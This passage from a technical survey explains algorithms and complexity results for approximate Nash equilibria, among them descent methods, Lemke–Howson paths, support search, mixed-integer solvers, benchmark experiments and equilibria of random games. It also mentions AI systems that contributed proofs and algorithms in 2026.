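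No algorithm that gives each player only one or two actions can guarantee an approximation better than 1/2. Consider a game with seven actions numbered 0 to 6, where action a beats a + 1, a + 2 and a + 4, counting on from 6 to 0. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and both get 1/2 if they choose the same action. For any two actions, there is a third that beats both. For example, 6 beats 0 and 1. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one player earns at most 1/2. If the opponent uses only one or two actions, that player could gain at least 1/2 by switching to an action that beats them all. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi used larger games of this kind to show that any guarantee below 1/2 requires strategies that use more actions as the game grows.

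### The descent method

Within about two years of the first results, researchers lowered the guarantee from 0.75 to 0.5, then to 0.382, 0.364 and finally 0.3393. Tsaknakis and Spirakis obtained the last of these with a descent algorithm. An equilibrium is a profile where f, the larger of the two players' regrets, is 0, so the algorithm starts from an arbitrary profile and reduces f step by step.

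The algorithm first adjusts the strategy of the player with the larger regret until the two regrets are equal. A linear program then finds the direction in which to change both strategies at once so that the larger regret falls fastest. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process until no direction lowers the larger regret noticeably.

The first phase can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. If we hold one player's strategy fixed, f is a convex function of the other's, so every local minimum is global. But when both strategies vary, f can have local minima above zero. The algorithm therefore has a second phase, which uses information from the last linear program.

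Call the stopping point (x₁, x₂). The linear program also returns a best response y₁ to x₂, a best response y₂ to x₁, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1. Define

λ = u₁(y₁, y₂) − u₁(x₁, y₂) and μ = u₂(y₁, y₂) − u₂(y₁, x₂).

So λ is what Row gains by playing y₁ instead of x₁ when Column plays y₂, and μ is the corresponding gain for Column. Moving only Column's strategy towards y₂ does not lower f, which implies f ≤ ρλ. Moving only Row's towards y₁ does not lower it either, which implies f ≤ (1 − ρ)μ. Dividing these by λ and μ and adding them up gives

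f ≤ λμ/(λ + μ).

Both gains are at most 1, so f is at most 1/2 at any stopping point. If f is close to 1/2, both gains must be close to 1, and then y₁ and y₂ do well against each other and form a better approximate equilibrium than the stopping point.

Suppose λ ≥ μ; in the other case the players swap roles. The second phase has Column play y₂, while Row plays y₁ with probability p and x₁ otherwise. Column has no regret against x₁ and at most 1 − μ against y₁, so his regret is at most p(1 − μ). Row earns at least pλ, so hers is at most 1 − pλ. The two bounds are equal when p = 1/(1 + λ − μ), which gives

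regret ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 + λ − μ).

The algorithm returns whichever of the two profiles has the smaller regret. The worst case occurs at λ ≈ 0.81 and μ ≈ 0.58, where both bounds are 0.3393. The full guarantee is 0.3393 + δ, where δ can be made arbitrarily small by running the algorithm longer.

### Breaking the one-third barrier

This record stood for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined the second phase and reached 1/3 + δ. Both guarantees are tight, meaning that there are games on which the algorithms do no better. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered the guarantee to about 0.30954 + δ. The new algorithm is deterministic and keeps the descent phase of Tsaknakis and Spirakis, but combines the resulting strategies with two additional mixing operations. Tsaknakis and Spirakis had suggested that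 further progress might need a radically different, perhaps randomised approach.

The LegoNE framework describes an algorithm as a short sequence of standard operations, such as taking a best response or mixing two strategies. Only a handful of strategies appear in such a sequence, so the payoffs among them form a short list of unknown numbers. Each operation implies some inequalities between these numbers. A computer can then find the largest regret that satisfies all the inequalities, which is an upper bound on the algorithm's regret in games of every size. For one three-step algorithm, this bound is 1/2. The bound may be too pessimistic, because some numbers that satisfy the inequalities may not belong to any real game.

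LegoNE had already improved the guarantee for three-player games from 0.6 to 0.5. For the two-player result, Li and Li had OpenAI's coding agent Codex search for new combinations. Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee. Li and Li began the work after Davit Gondauri wrote to them about a preprint with a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. This crosses the 1/3 barrier by a margin too small to matter, so they looked for a substantial improvement.

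### Why very small errors need quasi-polynomial time

Further work of this kind probably can't push the guarantee all the way down to zero. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes about n^(log n) steps, assuming PPAD-ETH, the conjecture that end-of-line instances of size M take time close to 2^M. This lower bound nearly matches the running time of the sampling algorithm.

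Hardness results for a fixed ε cannot show that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete unless PPAD-ETH is false. If the problem were PPAD-complete, the sampling algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time.

Rubinstein's reduction turns an end-of-line instance of size M into a game with about N = 2^√M actions per player. The logarithm of N is then √M, so

2^M = 2^(log N · log N) = N^(log N).

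For M = 100, the game has about a thousand actions, and N^(log N) is 2¹⁰⁰. An algorithm for the game much faster than this would also solve end-of-line too quickly.

The game encodes a function on points with roughly M coordinates. The square root arises because each action gives the values of a block of about √M of them. Two random blocks of this size share about one coordinate, so the players can check each other's values. Row tries to copy Column's point, and Column tries to match the function's value at Row's point, so both succeed only at a fixed point.

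The earlier constructions fail when regret is constant, because players can then get a small constant fraction of the coordinates wrong. In those constructions, consecutive points on a path differed in a single coordinate, which a player could ignore with almost no loss of payoff. Rubinstein therefore labelled the nodes with an error-correcting code, which makes consecutive points differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates. He also attached to each point a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a proof that one can check by reading a few random parts of it. With the PCP, a player who sees only some of the coordinates can compute the function at that point.

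The theorem does not give a value for the constant. Polynomial time is probably impossible for some tiny ε and is possible for ε = 0.30954, but nobody knows whether it is possible for 0.1 or even 0.01.

In the sampling algorithm, halving the tolerance ε quadruples the exponent of the running time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that, assuming PPAD-ETH and a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD, no algorithm can do substantially better when ε shrinks as the game grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Earlier techniques gave a lower bound with an exponent proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². They used blocks of the same size for both players, and when ε is small these blocks have too few coordinates in common. The new construction gives one player a few large blocks and the other many small ones. Listing every combination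 of values for a large block would take too many actions, so the construction keeps only a well-chosen subset. GPT-5.6 generated the paper's results.

### More players

The three-step algorithm extends to k players and guarantees an error of at most 1 − 1/k, which is 2/3 for three players and 0.9 for ten. Better two-player algorithms improve the guarantees for more players, but these still approach 1 as players are added, and any strategy profile has an error of at most 1. This left open whether some constant error below 1, perhaps 0.9, could be achieved in polynomial time for every fixed number of players.

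Assuming PPAD-ETH, Deng and colleagues showed that for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players C for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. They proved this by taking a small game that is hard to solve to within a tiny error and building from it a C-player game that remains hard even when a large error is allowed.

Each of the C players submits a sequence of t entries, and each entry names one action for every player of G. In each round, a filter scores every entry by how well its actions do in G against the remaining mix of entries. It then reduces the weight of sequences with low-scoring entries until a fraction q of the total weight is left. A player earns 1 if the filter never reduces their sequence's weight, and 0 otherwise.

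After t rounds the remaining weight is qᵗ, so the average payoff is at most qᵗ. If q were 0.9, for example, 44 rounds would bring it below 0.01. Suppose the players' strategies do not reveal an approximate equilibrium of G. Then in each round the players put so much weight on low-scoring entries that the filter never reaches the best ones. Everybody earns close to 0, but a player who submitted the best entry in every round would earn 1 almost every time, so the profile is not an ε-approximate equilibrium. Any ε-approximate equilibrium must therefore reveal an approximate equilibrium of G. Deng and colleagues used generative AI tools to find and simplify this proof.

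### Games on graphs and Pure-Circuit

Games with many players need a compact description, and the sampling algorithm no longer runs in quasi-polynomial time on them. Finding an approximate equilibrium with constant error can be PPAD-hard in such games, and proving this does not require assuming PPAD-ETH. For some classes of these games, researchers have found the exact error at which the problem becomes easy.

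Many of these results start from Pure-Circuit, a problem introduced by Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos. The input is a circuit, possibly with loops, and the task is to give each node the value 0, 1 or ⊥ (meaning "neither") so that every gate is satisfied. NOT and OR gates work as usual on 0 and 1, and a NOT gate with input ⊥ can output anything. With only these gates, setting every node to ⊥ would be a solution. The third kind of gate, PURIFY, has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs, and if the input is ⊥, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Adding PURIFY makes the problem PPAD-complete.

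In a game, a player who always chooses action 0 represents the value 0, one who always chooses action 1 represents 1, and any mixture of the two actions can represent ⊥. Unlike the addition gadget, the game does not have to do precise arithmetic, so it can tolerate much larger errors.

In graphical games with two actions per player, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2. A 1/2-approximate equilibrium requires no computation, because a player who plays each action with probability 1/2 earns the average of the two payoffs, and the better action can exceed this average by at most 1/2. If every action that a player uses must be within ε of the best one, the problem is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1.

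The same question arises for generalised circuits, the networks of addition, comparison and other gates that Chen, Deng and Teng used in their two-player proof. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that satisfying every gate to within ε is PPAD-complete for any constant ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time for ε of 1/6 or more. This threshold limits any hardness proof that starts from generalised circuits. The result for graphical games reaches 1/2 because its proof starts from Pure-Circuit, which avoids this limit.

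### What the AI proofs of October 2026 change

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein asked in 2016 whether generalised circuits stay hard to solve if some gates may fail completely. Their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, as stated in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), is that there are constants τ and γ above 0 for which it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction γ of the gates to within τ. It is named after the PCP theorem, which implies something similar for NP-complete problems. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos showed that γ can't be large, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time if more than a fifth of the gates may fail.

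Small constants can still be useful. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the conjecture carries over to Pure-Circuit, by replacing each gate with a fixed number κ of Pure-Circuit gates. This divides the allowed fraction of failures by κ, but the fraction remains above zero.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD*. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it among the theoretical computer science results in a release of 722 manuscripts. "Quasilinear" means that the reduction makes the problem only slightly larger, so combining it with PPAD-ETH weakens the resulting lower bound only slightly. Golowich's lower bound, which assumed both conjectures, now depends only on PPAD-ETH.

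Other results no longer need an unproved assumption beyond P ≠ PPAD. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, studied a market that assigns goods such as dormitory rooms by letting people spend artificial money on shares of them. They used PCP-for-PPAD to prove that computing its equilibrium prices is PPAD-hard, even when a constant error is allowed and there are only three possible values for a room.

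Later that month, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of SAT with at most three variables in each clause. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an independent algorithm, which a Claude model had found without human input. Both companies formalised their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

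In spite of its name, PPAD-ETH survives. One can write an end-of-line instance as a 3-SAT formula of about the same size, so the new algorithms do solve end-of-line a little faster than before. The saving is small, however. The running time in OpenAI's formal proof, as Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, reports it, is roughly 2 to the power of

n · (log log n)²/√(log n).

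The exponent is smaller than n by less than a factor of log n. Deng and colleagues point out that PPAD-ETH already allows for such logarithmic factors. If PPAD-ETH had instead assumed a lower bound of 2^(cM) on the running time, it would have been refuted along with ETH.

OpenAI's algorithm makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula with that many.

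### What an error of 0.3 means to a player

A player in a 0.3-approximate equilibrium may be giving up 30% of the range of payoffs. A bidder whose profit can fall between $0 and $1 million could be missing out on $300,000, and would have good reason to abandon the strategy.

In small games, the condition may not rule out any strategy profile. Chicken's payoffs run from 0 to 7, and a driver's largest possible regret is 2, when both are certain to dare. Scaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 reduces this regret to 2/7, or about 0.286. Every strategy profile in Chicken, including a certain crash, is therefore a 0.3-approximate equilibrium, and an algorithm with the record guarantee of 0.30954 could return any of them.

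The scaling also means that one extreme payoff can make all other differences in payoff look small. Suppose a crash gives each driver −100 instead of 0. The payoffs now span 107, so when both drivers yield, the regret drops from 1/7 to 1/107, or less than 0.01, even though each driver would still gain as much by daring as before. In a game whose payoffs include a rare disaster, even a tolerance of 0.01 may be too loose for ordinary decisions.

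Applications usually need an error much smaller than 0.3, and no known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees that for every two-player game. In practice, people run programs without such a guarantee and check the regret of the resulting strategies. Descent methods tend to reach errors far below their worst-case bounds on the usual test games.

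## Solvers for two-player games and how they perform

Most exact solvers for two-player games given as payoff tables follow a path to an equilibrium, search over supports, or use an integer-programming package. All of these can take exponential time, but they solve many games quickly. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) works through the following example, in which Row has three actions and Column has two. Row's payoff is listed first.

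| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

The game has three equilibria:

- Row plays Top and Column plays Left. Both earn 3.
- Row plays Middle with probability 3/5 and Bottom with 2/5, while Column plays Left with 1/3 and Right with 2/3. Row earns 4 and Column 2.4.
- Row plays Top with probability 2/3 and Middle with 1/3, while Column plays Left with 2/3 and Right with 1/3. Row earns 3 and Column about 2.67.

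### The Lemke–Howson path

Lemke and Howson published their algorithm in 1964. It uses Nash's condition that every action in a player's support must be a best response. Number Row's actions 1, 2 and 3 from top to bottom, and call Left 4 and Right 5. A strategy carries an action's number as a label in two cases:

- The action is the player's own and the strategy never uses it.
- The action is the opponent's and it is a best response to the strategy.

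If the two strategies together carry all five labels, every action is either unused or a best response, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The algorithm replaces probabilities with weights that need not sum to 1. Row's weights x and Column's weights y must satisfy these inequalities:

| Label | Row's weights | Column's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Top) | x₁ ≥ 0 | 3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 1 |
| 2 (Middle) | x₂ ≥ 0 | 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1 |
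| 3 (Bottom) | x₃ ≥ 0 | 6y₂ ≤ 1 |
| 4 (Left) | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 | y₁ ≥ 0 |
| 5 (Right) | 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 | y₂ ≥ 0 |

A set of weights has a label when the matching inequality holds with equality. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them back into probabilities. When all weights are zero, x has labels 1, 2 and 3 and y has labels 4 and 5. This pair has every label but is not a pair of strategies, so the algorithm uses it only as a starting point.

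The user chooses one label to drop, here label 2, so Row puts weight on Middle and x₂ rises from 0. The inequality for Left limits x₂ to 1/2, but the one for Right limits it to 1/4, so x₂ stops at 1/4 and Row's weights pick up label 5. Column's weights already have label 5, so Column drops it by putting weight on Right. The inequality for Bottom limits y₂ to 1/6. Label 3 now appears twice, and Row drops it by adding weight to Bottom. Each time one player's weights pick up a duplicate label, the other player drops it, until label 2 returns.

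| Step | Row's weights | Row's labels | Column's weights | Column's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0) | 4, 5 |
| 1 | (0, 1/4, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 0) | 4, 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1/4, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1/6) | 3, 4 |
| 3 | (0, 1/4, 1/6) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 1/6) | 3, 4 |
| 4 | (0, 1/4, 1/6) | 1, 4, 5 | (1/12, 1/6) | 2, 3 |

After step 4 the pair has all five labels. Dividing each vector by the sum of its entries gives (0, 3/5, 2/5) for Row and (1/3, 2/3) for Column, which is the second equilibrium in the list.

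Each step is a pivot, in which one inequality stops holding with equality and another starts to. A computer does this by exchanging two variables in a system of linear equations, as in the simplex method for linear programming. Along the way there is always exactly one duplicate label, so there are only two ways to move, and one of them leads back. The path therefore never returns to a point it has left, for the same reason as the walk through rooms in the proof of Sperner's lemma. Ties between inequalities can break this argument, and implementations avoid them by changing the payoffs very slightly.

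Dropping label 5 leads to the same equilibrium, while dropping 1, 3 or 4 leads to Top and Left. No choice leads to the third equilibrium. Von Stengel proves that the two ends of a path always have opposite index. The artificial start has index −1, so the algorithm can only end at an equilibrium of index +1 and can never find, for example, the mixed equilibrium of Chicken.

### Games that make the path exponentially long

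*Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) showed that Lemke–Howson can take exponentially many steps, which had been an open question for forty years. The proof uses a family of games in which both players have d actions, for even d. The inequalities in these games define polytopes whose corners can be described by simple patterns of zeros and ones. The algorithm's path for d actions contains copies of the paths for d − 2 actions, so the lengths of the longest paths grow like Fibonacci numbers. The longest path takes 20 steps with four actions per player and 88 with six, and it becomes about 4.2 times longer with every two further actions.

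In Savani and von Stengel's games, the path grows exponentially with the number of actions even with the best choice of label to drop. By their formulas, the shortest path has about 126 million steps with 50 actions per player and about 10¹⁶ with 100. At a million pivots a second, following it in the 100-action game would take about 350 years.

These square games are easy for other methods because their only equilibrium uses every action, so a program that tries the full supports finds it immediately. Savani and von Stengel therefore also built games with d actions for Row and 2d for Column, and shuffled the columns. All Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long in these games, and a program that tries supports of size d has to test about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ of them on average, or about 70 billion for d = 50.

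In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved that finding any of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson could return is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore very unlikely that an algorithm could quickly find the end of the path without following it. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

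The problem is this hard because the answer must be the end of one particular path. End-of-line accepts any end other than 0ⁿ, but there is no known quick way to check that the path from 0ⁿ leads to a given end. Lemke–Howson has one possible path for each label, so a hard game must be hard for all of them. Goldberg and colleagues put two copies of a hard game inside a larger one, so that at least one copy does not contain the dropped label. The theorem covers only the equilibria that Lemke–Howson finds, and a different algorithm could still find some other equilibrium faster.

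### Searching over supports

To test a support S₁ for Row and S₂ for Column, a linear program looks for probabilities p and q and expected payoffs v₁ and v₂ with

- Σ_b q(b) · u₁(a, b) = v₁ for every action a in S₁, and ≤ v₁ for every other action of Row
- Σ_a p(a) · u₂(a, b) = v₂ for every action b in S₂, and ≤ v₂ for every other action of Column
- p and q zero outside the supports, nowhere negative, and each summing to 1.

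The difficulty is the number of support pairs. Von Stengel notes that without ties, the two supports in an equilibrium always have the same size, which reduces the 21 pairs in the example to nine. The program in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) tries support pairs of equal size first, starting with the smallest. It also discards an action if some other action earns strictly more against everything in the opponent's support, since that action cannot belong to an equilibrium with the support being tested.

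In the example, the program first tries single actions and finds the equilibrium (Top, Left). If it continued to pairs of actions, it would have three pairs to try for Row. If Row uses Top and Bottom, Column earns 3 from Left against either action, but only 2 against Top and 0 against Bottom from Right, so the program eliminates Right. Column then has only one action left, and the program moves on without solving any equations.

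The method still takes exponential time in the worst case. With 300 actions per player, there are 90,000 pairs of single-action supports, about two billion pairs of two-action supports and about 2 × 10³⁶ pairs of ten-action supports. The method is fast when an equilibrium with very small supports exists, but impractical when the smallest one has ten actions per player, unless pruning removes almost all the pairs.

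### Mixed-integer programming

In 2005 Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer wrote the search for an equilibrium as a mixed-integer program, meaning a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every action a has a probability p(a) and a regret r(a), the amount by which it falls short of the player's best action. It also has a variable b(a) that is either 0 or 1. Let U be the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. The key constraints are

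p(a) ≤ 1 − b(a) and 0 ≤ r(a) ≤ U · b(a).

If b(a) = 0, action a must have zero regret, so it is a best response. If b(a) = 1, a must have zero probability. The solutions are therefore exactly the equilibria. The remaining constraints are linear.

A standard solver first lets the b variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It then sets one of them to 0 and to 1 in turn, solves again, and abandons a branch when its linear program has no solution. In the worst case it must try every combination of 0s and 1s, which is 32 for the example but 2²⁰⁰ for two players with 100 actions each. The early linear programs rule out little because fractional values loosen the constraints. At b(a) = 1/2, an action can have probability 1/2 and a regret of half the payoff range.

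The advantage of this method is that the user can add an objective. If the user chose to maximise the players' total payoff in the example, the solver would return the second equilibrium, with a total of 6.4. The support search returns Top and Left, with a total of 6, and Lemke–Howson returns one or the other depending on the dropped label. Maximising total payoff is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every game. Some versions of the program replace the hard constraints with penalties, so that a user who stops the solver early still has an approximate equilibrium.

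Which method is fastest depends on the test games and on whether the user wants any equilibrium or the best one. Sandholm and colleagues found that on standard test games their program was faster than Lemke–Howson but slower than the support search. On games they generated so that all equilibria have medium-sized supports, their program was much faster than the support search but slower than Lemke–Howson. For finding the best equilibrium, it was orders of magnitude faster than adapted versions of the other two methods.

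### The GAMUT experiments

*Understanding Game-Theoretic Algorithms* (Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues, 2004) introduced GAMUT, a program that generates test games from many classes in the economics and computer science literature. Before that, most tests had used only tables of independent random payoffs. Porter and colleagues ran their support search and Lemke–Howson on 100 two-player games from each of 24 GAMUT classes, with 300 actions per player. They stopped any run that reached 1,800 seconds. For Lemke–Howson they used the version in Gambit, a free software package for game theory.

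The support search had a lower median time than Lemke–Howson in every class. It solved far more games in several classes and fewer in only one, a model of firms choosing locations, where the difference was six games. On the games each program solved, the support search was typically 10 to 100 times faster on average. Porter and colleagues acknowledged that it benefited from CPLEX, a faster commercial package for the linear algebra, but did not think this explained the gap.

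They also tested random games with 100 to 1,000 actions per player, 20 at each size. The support search solved all of them. Lemke–Howson timed out on some games with 100 actions and solved none with more than 600.

Most of the test games had an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and the support search finds such equilibria in its first pass. Gambit's Lemke–Howson dropped the label of Row's first action in every game. Porter and colleagues also tried a version that follows the paths for all labels in parallel and stops at the first equilibrium. It was much faster than the standard version on most classes of game but slower than the support search.

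In covariance games, the two payoffs in each cell are random numbers with a chosen correlation. Both programs solved these games easily at a correlation of 0.9 but solved none at −0.9. The support search slowed down sharply as the correlation fell from 0 to −0.3, and Lemke–Howson slowed down at correlations about 0.3 higher. Porter and colleagues found that games with a more negative correlation have fewer equilibria. These equilibria tend to use about half of the actions, and there are more supports of that size than of any other. At a correlation of exactly −1 the game is zero-sum and a linear program solves it quickly, so a game that neither program can solve may still be easy for a different method.

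### A comparison from 2023

The December 2023 survey by Li and colleagues includes a more recent comparison. They wrote their own support enumeration in Python and took Lemke–Howson from NashPy, a popular Python library. They ran both on random games with 10, 100 and 1,000 actions per player, with a time limit of 60 seconds or the time a descent algorithm needed for the same game, whichever was longer.

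Support enumeration was fast with ten actions per player and timed out on everything larger. Lemke–Howson often failed even with ten because of overflow, where numbers in the calculation become too large for the computer's number format. Using 128-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues had first suspected ties, but changing the payoffs slightly helped in only a few cases. They concluded that neither algorithm is practical, especially for large games.

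This conclusion is too strong as a claim about the algorithms themselves. Eighteen years earlier, Porter and colleagues' support search had solved every random game with 1,000 actions, though their program had a much longer time limit, a careful search order, pruning and a commercial solver. The overflow is also a fault of the implementation. Using exact fractions avoids it, but the fractions become long and slow the pivots. The results do describe what happens when someone installs a standard Python library and runs it on a game.

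### Measured errors of approximation algorithms

Li and colleagues also measured the errors of the polynomial-time algorithms with guarantees. The table shows the average errors on random general-sum games with payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Algorithm | Guaranteed error | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step best responses | 0.5 | 0.209 | 0.282 | 0.332 |
| Two zero-sum games, after mixing | 0.382 | 0.244 | 0.309 | 0.326 |
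| Two zero-sum games, before mixing | none | 0.083 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Zero-sum game of payoff differences | 0.364 | 0.166 | 0.096 | 0.038 |
| Descent (Tsaknakis and Spirakis) | 0.339 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| Refined descent (Deligkas and others) | 0.333 | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.020 |

On random games with 1,000 actions, the error of the descent method is about one sixteenth of its guarantee. But random games of that size are easy to approximate. The average of 1,000 random payoffs is almost the same for every action, so playing all actions equally often already gives an error of about 0.03. The three-step algorithm has a far larger error because it uses at most two actions per player.

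In the algorithm with two zero-sum games, the step that provides the worst-case guarantee can make the result worse. The algorithm first computes, for each player, the strategy that minimizes the other's best payoff. In random games this pair of strategies is already very close to an equilibrium. If the computed values are above a threshold, the algorithm then mixes in best responses to guard against bad games, and the error with 1,000 actions rises from 0.007 to 0.326. A program can avoid this increase and keep the guarantee by computing the regrets of both pairs and returning the better one.

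The descent method of Tsaknakis and Spirakis had an average error below 0.05 at every size tested in nine GAMUT classes of games. With 1,000 actions, the average error was at most 0.022, and in four of the classes it was zero to four decimal places. But Fearnley, Igwe and Savani (2015), in *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games*, concluded that GAMUT is not a sufficient test bed for approximation methods. They also found a game on which none of their algorithms reached an error below 0.3189, which is close to the descent method's guarantee.

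A player's regret can also be small even when the strategy includes bad actions, as long as the player rarely uses them. In random games with 1,000 actions, the descent method's strategies included actions that fell short of the best one by 0.097 on average, more than four times the overall regret. With ten actions the shortfall was 0.288. A player who wants every action in the mixture to be close to the best needs to measure this shortfall, which is a stricter test than regret.

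Li and colleagues also tested five learning rules, under which both players repeatedly adjust their strategies in response to past play. In random games with 1,000 actions, the average strategies after 100,000 rounds had errors between 0.10 and 0.14, larger than the error from playing every action equally often. In most GAMUT classes, the rules converged to equilibria in which neither player randomises.

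### Choosing a solver

Almost any exact method works for a game with up to about ten actions per player, and the most useful tool is Gambit. It includes Lemke–Howson and support enumeration, and it can list several equilibria, which analysts often want for games of this size. *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games* (Turocy, 2007) extends Gambit to find all isolated equilibria by writing the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations and solving them with PHCpack. NashPy is convenient for teaching and quick experiments, but its Lemke–Howson results need checking.

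Listing every equilibrium soon becomes impractical as games grow, because some have too many. Savani and von Stengel's formula gives about eight million equilibria for their game with 20 actions for Row and 40 for Column.

To find one equilibrium of a game with a few hundred actions, it makes sense to look first for equilibria without randomisation, then for ones with very small supports, and then to run Lemke–Howson from several labels. In Porter and colleagues' tests on random games, Lemke–Howson became impractical somewhere between 100 and 600 actions. Those tests used machines from the early 2000s. A modern computer should do better, but perhaps not by much on hard games. With 300 actions per player, moving from two-action to three-action supports multiplies the number of support pairs by almost 10,000. If the equilibrium must maximise something, such as total payoff, a mixed-integer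 solver like CPLEX or Gurobi is the natural choice.

For games with 1,000 actions or more and no small-support equilibria, a descent method is the best general option. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the linear-programming solver carefully, because it causes most numerical failures. If the games all come from one known distribution, they suggest training a model to predict equilibria and starting the descent from its prediction. With any method, checking the regrets of the result catches errors such as overflow.

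Making the game smaller first also helps. In *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners*, Manson and Sanders (2026) modelled two miners racing to find the next block with quantum computers. A strategy specifies how many steps of a quantum search to run before each measurement, which gives far too many combinations to list in a payoff table. They kept only a sample of the possible step counts and solved the reduced game with Lemke–Howson. The equilibrium is exact only for the reduced game, so a miner might still gain by switching to a step count outside the sample.

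For games with successive moves, the payoff table is usually too large to work with. Path-following methods for these games avoid it by working on the game tree. A recent example, *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (Hou, 2026), follows a smooth path instead of moving from corner to corner.

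## Why many games are easier than the worst case

No known algorithm is fast on all two-player games, but Porter and colleagues' support search solved every random game with up to 1,000 actions per player. This may be because most games, or at least most test games, have an equilibrium that uses very few actions. Games from real applications also have structure, such as travel times that depend only on the number of cars on a road, which may rule out the hard cases.

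### Random games have equilibria on two actions

Suppose every payoff in an n × n table is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A given action of Row's is her best response to a given action of Column's with probability 1/n, and vice versa. Each of the n² cells is therefore an equilibrium with probability 1/n², so a random game has on average one pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises). For large n, about 37% of random games (a fraction 1/e) have none.

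*Nash Equilibria in Random Games* (Bárány, Vempala and Vetta, 2007) shows that a large random game nearly always has an equilibrium in which each player mixes two actions. For any two of Row's actions, we can plot each of Column's n actions as a point whose coordinates are Column's payoffs against those two. When Row mixes her two actions, Column's best response is the action whose point has the highest weighted average of coordinates, and that point lies on the upper right boundary of the cloud of points. Column can be indifferent between two best responses only if their points are neighbours on this boundary.

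Let N be the average number of neighbouring pairs on the boundary, and let K = n(n − 1)/2 be the number of pairs of actions that a player has. A given pair of Column's actions then qualifies with probability N/K. By the same reasoning, Row's pair qualifies against Column's with probability N/K, independently, because the players' payoffs are separate draws. There are K² ways to choose the two pairs, so the average number of these equilibria is

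K² · (N/K)² = N².

The average number of two-action equilibria, N, grows slowly but without limit, like log n for uniformly distributed payoffs and like √(log n) for normally distributed ones. A growing average alone would still allow many games to have none, but Bárány and colleagues showed that the probability of having none shrinks at least as fast as 1/(log n)² for uniform payoffs and 1/log n for normal ones.

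A program can also find these equilibria without testing every combination of a pair of actions from each player. With 1,000 actions per player, there are about 2.5 × 10¹¹ such combinations, but the program only has to compute the boundary of one cloud of 1,000 points for each pair of actions belonging to the same player, or about a million clouds in total.

Approximate equilibria of random games are easier still to find. If payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both players earn more than 0.9 in about one cell out of 100, and neither can gain more than 0.1 by switching strategies from such a cell. Checking random cells therefore finds a 0.1-approximate equilibrium after about 100 tries on average, however large the table is.

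### Fast usually and fast on average

An algorithm that is fast on nearly all games can still be slow on average. When its search for small supports fails, it has to fall back on a general method such as Lemke–Howson, for which the best known bound is about 2.598ⁿ steps. With 100 actions per player, this is about 10⁴¹ steps, so the fallback dominates the average unless the search fails less than once in 10⁴¹ games. A failure probability of 1/log n is far too large. Bárány and colleagues therefore left open whether any algorithm solves random games in polynomial expected time.

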